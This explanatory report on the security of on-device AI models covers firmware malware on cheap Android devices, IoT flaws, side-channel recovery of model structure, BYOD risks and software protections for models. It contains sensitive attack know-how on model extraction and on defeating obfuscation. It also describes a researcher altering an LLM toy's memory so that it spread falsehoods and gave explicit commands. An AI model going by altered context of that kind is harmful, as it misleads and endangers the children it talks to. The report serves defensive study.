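### When can the attack reach someone else?

Someone who has altered their own copy of the bank's app can harm another customer only by getting the altered app or a crafted input to that customer.

Unlike a hostile supplier, an outside attacker needs a way to get an altered model onto the victim's phone. Sang and colleagues assume that victims install the altered app from an unofficial app store. This can work, but it doesn't reach people who get the app from Google Play, and the attacker cannot sign the altered app with the bank's key. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker could also intercept a model while an app is downloading it, or use a malicious app to replace a model kept in shared storage, but they tested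 neither route on a large scale.

Huang and colleagues argued in a July 2026 survey that access to a model does not by itself make an attack practical. The attacker still has to get a crafted input into the victim's app or change the model without anyone noticing. The survey describes adversarial attacks on deployed apps as impracticable and detectable because they require control of the input or a repackaged app. An attack that gets this far may still fail on the victim's hardware. For example, one attack drains the battery by making a model do calculations it would normally skip, but it may have no effect on chips that do those calculations anyway.

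The argument applies well to Li and colleagues' demonstration with a traffic sign app. A sticker made the app read a stop sign as "no stopping", but only because the researchers had already altered the model. Someone who put such stickers on real signs would also have to get the altered model onto drivers' phones.

It fails for identity checks because the fraudster controls the phone. The harm then falls on the bank and the person whose name the fraudster used.

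The argument is also weak when strangers supply the input. The survey assumes that users normally control what their apps process, but the sender of a message chooses the picture that SafetyCore examines. Someone who wants to send an unwanted explicit picture can prepare it using the copy of the model on their own phone. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same problem, because spammers and malware writers choose the input. Deng and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who can send inputs to the victim's app but cannot access the phone itself.

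A model on a phone can also help someone attack a model on a server. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) examined 19 pairs of image models, each with a server model and a more efficient version for devices. In the worst case, every adversarial example made with the device version also fooled the server version. If the bank keeps its main face model on a server but puts a compressed version in the app, a fraudster can use the app's version to prepare pictures meant to fool the server's model.

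## What is different about IoT devices and cheap connected hardware?

Most of the attacks described so far begin after someone has bought a phone and started using it, but a cheap tablet or TV box may already contain malware when it leaves the factory. Devices such as cameras and robot vacuums are also easy to buy and take apart, and a secret found inside one sometimes gives access to thousands of others.

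### Keenadu: malware built into the firmware

In February 2026 Kaspersky described Keenadu, malware it had found in the firmware of Android tablets from several makers. Keenadu could infect people who merely switched on a new tablet or accepted an official update, whereas SparkCat could read photos only if someone installed an infected app and gave it permission.

*Divide and conquer*, Kaspersky's technical account on Securelist, traces the Keenadu infection to a core Android library that every app needs. The attackers had added a single call to their own code inside the library function that apps use to write to the system log. Android starts all apps from one parent process, called Zygote. Keenadu got into Zygote through the library, so every app received a copy of the malware as it started. The security company Sophos points out that an attacker in that position effectively controls the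 whole device.

A central copy of the malware controlled the copies inside apps. It ran in the process that runs Android's system services, which has the highest privileges. It could load extra code into any app, grant or revoke any app's permissions, and find the device's location. On such a tablet, the fictional bank's face check would run in the same process as the malware. The malware could then read the decrypted model and the camera pictures, as a malicious SDK could, even though the bank had shipped a clean app.

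The infected firmware had valid signatures. Kaspersky examined the firmware that one maker, Alldocube, publishes for its tablets and found that all of it was signed with Alldocube's keys. Someone who had only broken into the update server would not normally have had those keys, so Kaspersky thinks it highly probable that the malware got in while the firmware was being built. Kaspersky also learned that the malicious file had been in a source code folder for components from the chip maker MediaTek. It was disguised as one of them, but MediaTek has no such component. The tablet makers may have known nothing about it. Verified Boot could not have stopped the malware, because it confirms only that the maker signed the firmware.

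The first firmware for one Alldocube tablet, from November 2023, was clean, but every later version up to May 2024 contained Keenadu, so an owner who installed each update would have infected a clean device. This model had a trusted execution environment, which it used to protect films from copying, but that did not keep the malware out of Android. Alldocube has since sent Kaspersky several new firmware versions, and Kaspersky found them clean.

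A short test of a new tablet would probably have missed the Keenadu malware. The attackers' server sent no harmful modules until two and a half months after Keenadu first ran on a device. Keenadu also shut down if the device was set to the Chinese language and a Chinese time zone.

Owners cannot delete Keenadu from an infected core library. Android keeps that part of the system read-only, and the tablet would not start without the library. Kaspersky recommends that owners install clean firmware before using the tablet again.

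### What Keenadu's operators did with their access

Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules, with the highest numbers in Russia, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands. The true number is probably much higher, because Kaspersky can count only people who use its products. But the figure also includes people whose firmware was clean and who encountered a module in an ordinary app.

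Most of the Keenadu modules Kaspersky obtained made money from advertising. Some clicked on ads, and another claimed payment for app installations that no ad had caused. A module for the Chrome browser sent the user's searches to the attackers and could redirect them to a different search engine. Kaspersky could not get the modules meant for the Amazon, SHEIN and Temu shopping apps, so its list of what Keenadu did is incomplete.

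On some devices, Kaspersky found Keenadu's loader, the part that fetches other modules, inside the face recognition service that unlocks the screen. Kaspersky had never seen a Trojan in such a service, which contains trained face models. It does not report that anyone stole face pictures, stored face data or the models, but theft was presumably possible, because code inside the service would normally have the service's own access to all three. The loader started when the screen turned on or off, when the device began charging or when a network became available. These events are unrelated to faces, which suggests that the attackers wanted a system app that runs often and did not care much what it was for. Kaspersky still advises owners to avoid using face recognition on these devices if they can't replace the service.

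Kaspersky also found one of Keenadu's ad-clicking modules in smart camera apps that users had downloaded more than 300,000 times from Google Play. The attackers had set the module to run in only one of these apps, so it probably affected far fewer people. Kaspersky reports no theft of video. Google removed the malware after Kaspersky reported it.

### BADBOX 2.0 and Midnight Mimosa

Keenadu is related to several other malware platforms, including BADBOX, which HUMAN Security first described and whose second generation is called BADBOX 2.0. Kaspersky found what it believes is a BADBOX variant that, like Keenadu, ran inside every app. This variant had installed Keenadu's loader on some devices. Kaspersky thinks that different people run the two platforms and that Keenadu's developers probably took ideas from BADBOX's code. Besides its use in advertising, BADBOX had a module that stole login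 details for Telegram and Instagram and contained unused code for doing the same with WhatsApp.

In October 2026 the security company Bitdefender described Midnight Mimosa, ad-fraud malware that comes preinstalled on budget phones with MediaTek chips. Bitdefender saw it on thousands of devices in more than 150 countries over roughly two years, according to *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Low-cost Android phones are arriving with malware that owners can't uninstall* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some of the phones were counterfeits with names such as "S25 Ultra". The two most common models, however, were from the real brands Doogee and Cubot.

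Unlike Keenadu, which hides in a library, Midnight Mimosa is a separate system app. It is labelled "System", has no icon and carries the phone's platform signature. Bitdefender noticed it because it behaved unlike a system component, repeatedly turning on sensitive permissions and silently installing and removing unrelated apps. Its operators used the phones for ad and click fraud. They also used them as residential proxies, relaying other people's internet traffic through the owner's connection so that it seemed to websites to come from the owner's home.

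Some suppliers may add such malware themselves. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro blamed fierce competition among manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Android phones are shipping with malware already installed*. The price of phone firmware had fallen until suppliers could no longer charge for it, so some made money from hidden plugins instead. This explanation may not fit Keenadu, because Kaspersky did not establish who put the malicious file in the source code.

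None of these reports describes anyone using infected firmware to steal models. A thief has little reason to, because they could buy one device and copy the model from it. Thousands of infected devices are more useful for their internet connections, ad clicks and user accounts. Owners' recordings and face data are more at risk than the models, because each device holds different data and the operators can load new modules at any time.

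### One opened vacuum, many exposed homes

An IoT device usually stores its firmware, keys and any on-device model in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. If the maker has neither locked nor encrypted this memory, someone who opens the case can copy all of it. Many circuit boards also have a debug port, which engineers use during development and makers sometimes leave working in the finished product.

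In 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and used its debug console to extract the certificate that identifies the vacuum to the company's cloud servers. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum's commands. The servers should have limited each certificate to its own vacuum's inbox, but a certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same AWS region, the area served by one cluster of Amazon's data centres. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands on other Shark vacuums* (James, 2026) reports that the receiving vacuum would run these commands as root.

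An attacker could have watched through the vacuum's camera, copied its stored map of the home and read the Wi-Fi password, which it kept unencrypted. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (about 44%) responded in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. Tokay0 warned that the exact number of vulnerable devices is hard to estimate, and the count does not show that anyone broke into these homes.

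Each vacuum had its own certificate, so the usual advice to give every device a unique key would not have prevented this. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, who calls the flaw a failure to separate authentication from authorisation. The servers correctly checked that a certificate was genuine, but not what its holder was allowed to do. Better protection of the debug port would have made the certificate harder to get, while stricter server rules would have made it nearly useless against other homes.

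SharkNinja, the manufacturer, learned of the flaw in March and fixed it on July 20, three days after Malwarebytes and James wrote about it. Because the flaw was on the servers, the company could protect every vacuum at once. Before the fix, owners could only turn off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi.

Some makers use one key for a whole product line. PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found a single key in the Android app of Meari Technology, a Chinese camera maker, that gave access to 1.1 million baby monitors and security cameras. He did not have to open a camera to find it. Meari's cameras are sold under many other brand names, so a parent who rejects one brand may unknowingly buy the same camera from another. In eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security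 Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*, Larry Pesce, also of Finite State, blames thin profit margins and the difficulty of saying which company is responsible. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported that a security token from Azdoufal's own DJI vacuum had given him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries.

The flaws in the vacuums and cameras exposed homes without affecting any AI model. In October 2026, Azdoufal showed that he could also change what an AI toy called Eiliko told its owner. Eiliko is a small robot that talks through a large language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active robot. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles.

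Azdoufal then altered the memory of a robot belonging to a reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, and changed how its language model responded. The robot called the reporter by the wrong name, insisted the Earth was flat and told her not to believe her teacher. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could do this to the whole fleet at once, though he demonstrated it on only one robot. He did not need a copy of the model's weights, because he could change the information and settings that shaped its answers.

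### Reading a model's structure from outside the chip

Even if the maker has locked the memory, an attacker can measure the chip while it runs the model. A chip's power use changes as its transistors switch, and the changing currents produce a weak electromagnetic signal that a probe can pick up. A neural network computes its layers one after another, so a recording of this signal, called a trace, has a section for each layer.

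Larger layers generally leave larger sections in the trace. Suppose the first layer slides 2 × 2 pixel filters across a 28 × 28 pixel picture. Each filter fits in 27 × 27 = 729 positions and needs four multiplications in each, so eight filters take 23,328 multiplications and 32 filters take 93,312. The second layer then receives 8 or 32 filtered pictures, so its section of the trace changes too, even if its own settings stay the same.

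In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used this effect to recover the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip whose internal design Google does not publish. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board that contains the chip, then moved a probe over the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find the strongest signal. They needed only one trace of the target model.

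In their search, each layer could have any of 5,528 combinations of type and settings. Testing every possible pair of layers would have meant about 31 million combinations for the first two layers alone, so they worked out one layer at a time. They ran all 5,528 candidates for the first layer on the same chip, recorded a trace of each and compared it with the target's trace. They measured the similarity with Pearson's correlation:

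r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

aᵢ and bᵢ are the signal strengths of the two traces at moment i, and ā and b̄ are their averages. r is 1 if the traces rise and fall together exactly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The candidate with the highest r became the first layer, and the end of its trace showed roughly where the second layer began. The researchers then kept the first layer fixed and tried 5,528 candidates for the second, so two layers took 11,056 candidates instead of 31 million.

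The researchers tested 18 image models with between 28 and 242 layers. Average accuracy was 99.91%, and they recovered 14 of the models without an error. The mistakes were small, and in one model they mistook a layer with 965 nodes for one with 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the smallest model would take three and a half days and the largest about a month.

In the experiments behind the accuracy figure, the researchers assumed that the attacker correctly guesses how the layers connect. In 17 of the models, some layers combine the outputs of two or more earlier layers. The trace shows that such a layer exists, but not always which earlier layers feed it. For one kind of combining layer, the researchers could find out by setting some of the target's weights to zero, but they did not show how an attacker would do this on a real device. That method failed for the other kind.

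The researchers could also load their own models onto the board and make it signal the start of each run. A finished product might not allow either. Perhaps an attacker could record the candidates on a second board with the same chip, but the researchers did not test this.

The attack recovers the model's structure but not its weights, which are usually the expensive part. Many developers use well-known public designs, so the structure alone may be worth little. But an attacker who knows the structure can then try to extract the weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that extracted weights from Arm microcontrollers and NVIDIA's small AI computers.

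Such attacks typically work on one small part of the calculation at a time. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer can have at most 256 values. For each value, the attacker predicts how the chip's power use would vary over many known inputs, then checks which prediction best fits the measurements.

*No TPU Left Behind* also presents a defence that works on Edge TPUs people already own. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same effect, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. With two versions of each of 28 layers, there are 2^28, or about 268 million, possible combinations. The attacker's measurements then come from runs with different weights, which makes each weight harder to work out.

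In a standard leakage test, the defence reduced leakage from most of a network to below the level testers consider detectable, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Parts of the network could still leak, and the defence is not meant to hide the network's structure. It also makes the model larger and slower in proportion to the number of versions. The Edge TPU has no "if" instruction, so for some layers it has to calculate every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

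An attacker who could read the model file directly from flash memory would rarely bother to probe the device for side-channel leaks. Side channels therefore matter most for makers who have already blocked easier attacks.

### Which defences small chips can afford

The smallest AI devices run on microcontrollers, which are cheap chips with slow processors and little memory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues on which protections these chips can run.

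| Protection | Practical on a microcontroller? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Checks the maker's signature on the firmware before starting it |
| Read-out and write locks | Yes | Stop people from copying or overwriting the chip's memory through its normal connections |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Makes the model harder to fool with altered inputs |
| Masking | No | Mixes random values into the calculations so that power traces reveal less |
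| Obfuscation | No | Disguises the model or its code |
| TLS | No | Encrypts traffic between the device and a server |

The practical protections add little or no computation while the model runs. Secure boot checks a signature at start-up, a lock is a hardware setting, and adversarial training happens on the developer's computers. But masking adds computation the whole time the model is running.

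The survey covers only microcontrollers, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues stress that larger devices can run stronger defences. A maker of robot vacuums with cameras and cloud accounts therefore can't blame the limits of microcontrollers for leaving traffic or passwords unencrypted.

Even the affordable protections have gaps. Secure boot would have accepted Keenadu, because the firmware had a valid signature, and read-out locks don't protect against a probe held over the chip. Secure boot can also have flaws. According to TechRepublic's *875 Million Android Phones Face Risk Due to Hidden Chip Flaw*, researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, found one in the start-up process of MediaTek chips. Someone with a locked phone could connect it by USB, extract the keys that encrypt its storage, and then work out the PIN in seconds. A stolen phone is at risk even if it has never run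 a malicious app.

Makers can fix many of these flaws only with new firmware, and they may stop supplying it while the device is still in use, unless IoT security law requires longer support. A device sold under another company's brand can be harder to update, because the brand may depend on the manufacturer for the fix, and the manufacturer on the chip maker. If the firmware isn't updated, any AI model built into it stays out of date too. NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, has seen malware preinstalled in Android TVs and TV boxes, some of it in write-protected firmware where users cannot remove it. The centre advises people to stop using such a device if the manufacturer does not offer a fix.

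## What changes when the device belongs to an employee?

Many firms let staff read work email and use company apps on their own phones, an arrangement called bring your own device (BYOD). Suppose a fraud analyst at the fictional bank does this. The bank doesn't decide which phone she buys, when she installs updates or which other apps she uses. Her phone might be one of the cheap models that come with malware installed, or too old to get security fixes. She also picks her own AI assistant and may let it read her screen.

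NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its 2023 guidelines on managing mobile devices that an employer knows little or nothing about where a personal phone came from or whether someone has modified it. The phone may be rooted or contain malware that its owner hasn't noticed. An employer can exclude the worst hardware by publishing a list of approved models, but employees still control what else they install on an approved phone.

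### How company data reaches a personal AI feature

On Android, employers usually separate work use from personal use with a work profile, an employer-managed area of the phone with its own apps and files. On iPhones, the employer can install managed apps and set rules for the data in them. Both can keep work files away from personal apps, but an AI feature can often get the information in those files without opening them.

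Say the analyst receives a customer's complaint in her work email. A notification shows the first lines, and a personal app that summarises notifications can read them. She opens the message and asks her AI assistant to explain what is on the screen. She types a reply with an AI keyboard that improves her wording, so the keyboard's maker may receive the text. She might also send the attached PDF to a chatbot, or photograph a whiteboard of case notes.

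The table shows which of these routes are usually open if the employer leaves the settings alone.

| Route to a personal AI feature | Open on an Android work profile? | Open with managed apps on an iPhone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a work file with a personal app | No | Yes |
| Typing in a work app with a personal keyboard | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant reading the screen | Yes | Only if the owner shares the screen or a screenshot, for other companies' assistants |
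| A personal app reading work notifications | Yes | Generally no |
| A photo taken with the personal camera app | Yes | Yes |

On iPhones, the employer can turn on a restriction that stops work files from opening in personal apps and keeps personal keyboards out of work apps. The default for copying and pasting text depends on the management software. No setting for work apps protects the whiteboard photo, because it is in the analyst's personal gallery from the start. Malware such as SparkCat, whose 2026 variant hid in business messengers, could find it there.

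Android deliberately lets apps with access to notifications see those from managed profiles too, though employers can restrict this. Reynolds explains this access in *Store uids in listener filters*, a note on a change to Android's code.

Screen reading may be harder to block. In September 2026 an administrator complained on a forum for companies that manage Android devices that assistants such as Gemini could grab content. Android has a setting to block this, but Microsoft insisted that it was not available for BYOD phones, according to GMenzies (2026) in *AssistContentPolicy management type availability*. This one administrator's account doesn't show that any company lost data. But if a specialist cannot tell whether the setting covers personal phones, many employers have probably not used it. Some of these settings also require a minimum version of Android, according to Google's reference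 for them, *REST Resource*, and an employer cannot count on having that version when staff buy their own phones.

If the assistant uses an on-device model, the complaint may never leave the phone, although the app may keep it in a chat history or search index. If the assistant uses a server, the complaint goes to another company under the analyst's personal account, where the bank can't see or delete it. When she leaves her job, the bank can erase its own apps from her phone, but the text stays in her assistant's history.

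### Managing the phone or only the work apps

An employer can manage the whole phone or only the apps that handle company data. With whole-device management, the employee enrols the phone and accepts the employer's rules. The employer can then require a passcode, block features, check for outdated software and lock or erase the phone remotely. Depending on the settings, it may also be able to see which apps are installed and where the phone is.

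An employer can manage just the work apps on a phone without enrolling the device. It can update those apps, limit what they share and remove company data from them. NIST suggests that this approach may ease employees' privacy concerns. However, the employer has less control over the rest of the phone, including a malicious keyboard or a missing security update. A work profile is a compromise that requires enrolment but, on a personal phone, mostly limits the employer's control to the profile.

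None of these arrangements protects company data once someone has compromised the operating system. The operating system uses software to separate work apps from personal ones, so an attacker with root, like the researchers who took over the Pixel 9, could read the analyst's work email as easily as her family photos. Keenadu would not need to bypass that separation, because it ran inside every app, presumably including those in a work profile.

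Management software can look for signs of rooting and cut off a suspicious phone's access to company servers, which limits the damage by stopping the attacker from downloading anything more. But the software relies on the operating system to report the phone's condition, and a compromised system can send false reports. Attestation, in which the phone's hardware or platform signs a statement about its software, makes these reports harder to fake.

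### The Stryker attack

Device management can also spread an attack from a company to its employees' phones. On March 11, 2026, attackers got into the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment with 56,000 employees. They then used Microsoft Intune, Stryker's device management software, to erase the company's devices. Five days later, Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter to customers that the attack had disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. The attack did not affect the company's medical products, but some patients had to wait for operations because personalised implants shipped late.

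The case concerns management software, not AI, but it matters for BYOD because employees who enrol their phones expose them to anyone who can use or steal their employer's administrator accounts.

Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. It said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026), but it had an obvious reason to exaggerate. An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). Stryker did not give a number in its letter. BleepingComputer's source also said the attackers had taken over one administrator's account and created another with full powers.

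The letter also told customers that the attackers had deployed no malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on March 23, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that let the attackers run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread. The attackers did not need malware to erase devices, because Intune has a command for that.

The evidence that the attackers erased employees' own phones comes from employees, most of them anonymous, because Stryker's letter mentions mobile devices but not who owned them. One employee told the Irish Examiner that every personal phone with Outlook on it had been erased. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes unconfirmed posts on Reddit, including one from someone in Australia who reported losing all the personal data on their enrolled devices. People who had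 used their phones to generate login codes could no longer get into many of their accounts. Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026), a security firm's bulletin from the same day, adds that many employees lost photos and the eSIM details that connect a phone to its mobile network.

The bulletin describes these as personal phones with Intune work profiles, which is odd because an employer can normally erase only the work profile on a personal Android phone. Having Outlook installed would not normally let an employer erase the whole phone either. Perhaps the phones were under whole-device management and employees didn't know how that differed from a work profile. So many people told similar stories that the attackers probably did erase some personal phones, but "everyone with Outlook" looks like an overstatement.

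A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can erase devices. It also recommended using logins that resist phishing and giving each administrator only the powers they need. Companies should do all three, because if the attackers did create their own account with full powers, they might have been able to approve their own request.

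*The Stryker Attack*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, calls compromises of device management software rare but not new. In 2020, attackers used a multinational company's management software to install a banking Trojan on its devices. An attacker who stayed hidden could therefore do worse than erase phones. Forrester also notes that bring-your-own-device (BYOD) agreements commonly let the employer erase some or all of a phone after a security incident, and make employees responsible for backing up their own files.

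### What NIST recommends

NIST's *Mobile Device Security* (2023) is a guide to BYOD based on a system that the agency and several technology companies built in a laboratory. It combines five kinds of protection:

- device management, which sets rules and can remove only the company's apps and data;
- software on the phone that watches for malicious apps, phishing and network attacks;
- a service that examines apps for risky behaviour;
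- an encrypted connection to the company's network;
- a trusted execution environment, which helps the phone check its software at start-up.

The guide's examples of privacy risks include employers accidentally deleting personal data, employees feeling watched, and employees feeling compelled to accept data collection they didn't expect. The remedies it suggests include turning off the collection of location data and lists of personal apps, and sending only work apps' traffic through the company's network. If the analyst has a risky personal app, the bank can remove the work profile and leave the app alone.

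These measures conflict to some extent. A bank that does not collect the list of personal apps will not learn that the analyst has installed a keyboard with a bad reputation. Security products that share data about her phone also give more companies information about it.

NIST tested the guide's arrangement in a laboratory and assumed that commercial products would perform as their vendors describe, so the guide is not proof that the whole arrangement works. It also predates much of today's on-device AI. Its nine example threats include outdated phones and accidental cloud backups, but not AI assistants. Its advice to restrict the flow of data between work and personal apps still applies, but employers now also have to consider keyboards, screen reading and notifications, as well as files.

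### Personal phones, company phones or servers

The bank could ban work on personal phones. This costs little and keeps employees' private lives out of the bank's view. But if the bank offers no alternative, some staff will forward documents to their private email or photograph their screens, and the bank will have even less control than under BYOD. A ban suits jobs that people can do entirely at a desk.

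Supplying phones solves more of the problem. The bank can choose a model with reliable updates, limit the apps and decide which AI assistant may run. If attackers erase the phone, the analyst does not lose her family photos. But the bank has to buy and support the phones, and she has to carry two. Some employers allow private use of the company phone so that employees need only one, but this can be worse for privacy than a work profile on her own phone. According to NIST, the information on such a phone belongs to the employer. A company phone is also no safer from a flaw like the one in Dolby's decoder, which affected both company-owned and personal Pixels.

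The bank could instead keep its data and models on servers. In one version, which NIST calls virtual mobile infrastructure, the analyst's app displays a virtual phone that runs in a data centre. Someone who compromises her real phone can watch the screen and perhaps act in her name while she is logged in. They can't copy the database from the phone, because it isn't stored there, and the bank can end the session. But she can't work without a connection, and a personal assistant on her phone that reads the screen can still read what the app displays.

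The case for using a server is stronger for models than for documents. Suppose the bank builds a model that scores transactions for fraud and puts it in an app for its analysts. An analyst could copy the model from her own phone and sell it to a criminal, who could test transactions against it until one passed. Separating work apps from personal apps would not prevent this, because the attacker owns the phone. If the model stays on a server, the analyst can only request scores, and the bank can notice if she requests thousands.

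Managing only the work apps on a personal phone seems reasonable for email, calendars and ordinary documents, provided that the employer keeps work data out of personal AI features and refuses access to phones without recent updates. Staff who handle customer records every day should have a company phone and not use it for personal things. A model that would help criminals should run on a server, whoever owns the phone. Managing the whole of a personal phone is the hardest arrangement to defend. It exposes the employee's location, apps and photos to the employer's mistakes and to anyone who breaks into the employer's systems, but it cannot protect the company's data from an attacker with root access.

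## What do encryption, obfuscation and other software protections achieve?

The fictional bank can protect its face model by keeping it on a server, or by encrypting or disguising the copy on the phone. It can also tie the model to its app, hide a mark of ownership in it, or ask Google or Apple to vouch for the customer's phone. Only keeping the model on a server puts it out of reach of someone who controls the phone, and the other measures mostly slow that person down.

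### Keeping the model and the decision on a server

If a bank keeps its model only on its server, an attacker can't copy it from the phone. The same is true of API keys, system prompts and rules such as payment limits. An attacker can still send pictures to the server and study the answers, but the bank can count and limit the requests.

A limit on queries has to be low because some attacks need very few. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe GenDroid, an attack on the Android malware detector Drebin that needs only the detector's answers. It succeeded 99.12% of the time with 77 queries on average, while earlier methods needed more than 1,000. A bank can allow each customer only a few face checks a day, but a photo app that people use all day cannot set such a low limit. Even with the bank's limit, a fraudster with many accounts could spread the queries among them.

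If a bank keeps a model on the phone for speed, its server can repeat the important decisions. The phone might check that the picture is sharp and shows a face, while the server compares the face with the customer's record and checks the amount and the recipient. This protects against an altered model on the phone, but not against a false camera feed.

Moving a model to a server loses the main benefits of on-device AI, which Huang and colleagues' survey lists as privacy, speed and offline use. One breach at the bank could expose every customer's face picture, and each answer has to wait for the network. The bank hardly needs offline use, since a payment requires a connection anyway. But an app that warns blind people about obstacles has to keep working in a tunnel, so its model should run on the phone.

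A developer can also split the model so that the phone runs the first layers and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the rest. This keeps the server's part of the model secret, but the numbers may still reveal the input picture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed recognisable pictures from such numbers after as many as 42 layers.

### Encrypting the model file

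Encryption stops people who unpack an app to look for a readable model. On Apple devices, it takes developers little work. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, a developer creates a key and adds a setting to the build. The phone fetches the key when the app first loads the model, so only the first load needs a connection. Apple says the model stays encrypted in transit and in storage, and the decrypted copy exists only in memory.

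Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tried to break this protection. He worked out how Apple arranges the encrypted file, but he could not get the key because Apple had heavily disguised the code that requests and stores it. He then attached a debugger to the running app and called the model through it. This let him choose the model's inputs and change its predictions without decrypting the file himself.

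A fraudster who did this to the bank's app could test videos against the face model. But they could not easily move the model into another app or use its weights to calculate misleading pixels, because they would first have to copy the decrypted model from memory, which Pastuszak does not report doing. So encryption still gives some protection against a phone's owner, especially one without a jailbreak.

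Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so in principle a phone could use it to run a model without decrypting it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues warn that this may be impractical on devices with limited resources.

In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues attribute the rarity of encryption to how little app developers know about model theft and ways to prevent it.

### Disguising the model

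Obfuscation changes how a model looks without changing its answers. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) presents a tool that disguises LiteRT models in five ways:

- It gives the layers random names.
- It moves the weights from the model file into the compiled runtime.
- It records false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds layers that do nothing useful.

The tool's developers tested it on ten models. The disguised models gave exactly the same answers as the originals on 1,000 random inputs, but on average they took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. Each app would also grow by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, because every renamed layer needs its own code in the runtime.

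Obfuscation fails when the model runs, because the runtime still has to find the right operation for each layer and give it the right weights, even if the layer's name is meaningless. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that intercepts the weights at that moment. It finds decoy layers by making each layer in turn pass its input on unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is a decoy. The tool extracted 98.76% of the weights in 5 to 20 minutes per model.

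Zhou and colleagues then designed a disguise that stays in place while the model runs. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 5. An input of 2 gives 30. DynaMO might halve the first weight to 1.5 and double the second to 10. The answer is still 2 × 1.5 × 10 = 30, but neither original weight ever appears in memory. In general,

(W₂ / a)(a W₁ x) = W₂ W₁ x

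where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and a is a random number between 0 and 1. DynaMO chooses the pairs of layers at random and includes decoys among them. The decoys now affect the answer, so an attacker can no longer find them by switching them off.

| | No protection | Earlier obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the tool extracted | – | 98.76% | 52.52% |
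| Layer types it identified | – | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Time for 1,000 inputs on a phone | 73.9 seconds | 74.3 seconds | 74.8 seconds |
| Memory | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |

DynaMO uses 28% more memory than an unprotected model, mostly because it builds on the earlier obfuscation.

The fall to 52.52% makes DynaMO look stronger than it is, because the figure measures only how many extracted weights match the originals. In the example, a thief who extracts 1.5 and 10 has failed by this measure, yet those two weights together still turn 2 into 30. The app works only if the hidden parts combine to give the right answer, so a complete copy of the disguised model should work too. Zhou and colleagues tested DynaMO against older tools and their own tool for defeating earlier obfuscation, but not against an attacker who had adapted to DynaMO.

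They also did not test side channels. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identifies a model's structure from how long each operation takes on a phone's graphics chip. It was 97.2% accurate even when the operations had disguised names.

Another tool, CustomDLCoder, turns the whole model into C or C++ code, so there is no model file for attackers to find. But they can also recover models from compiled code. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that REDLC, a tool from 2024, did this for 18 common models with 99% accuracy.

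Obfuscation is worth considering against thieves who run automatic tools on thousands of apps and move on when one fails. It will not stop a competitor who is willing to spend a few weeks on one valuable model. But if the face-check vendor obfuscates its model, the bank will find it harder to inspect the model for a backdoor.

### Binding a model to its app

A developer can make a model useless outside its own app. *MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang) subtracts a secret number from each weight in selected layers. If a weight is 0.5 and the secret number is 0.3, the file stores 0.2. The developer's app adds 0.3 to get 0.5 again. An app without the secret number runs the model with the wrong weights. In one demonstration, the stolen model identified a photo of a table and chairs as a purse.

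MMGuard also checks for tampering. When the app first loads the model, it calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash does not match the stored one, the app does not use the model.

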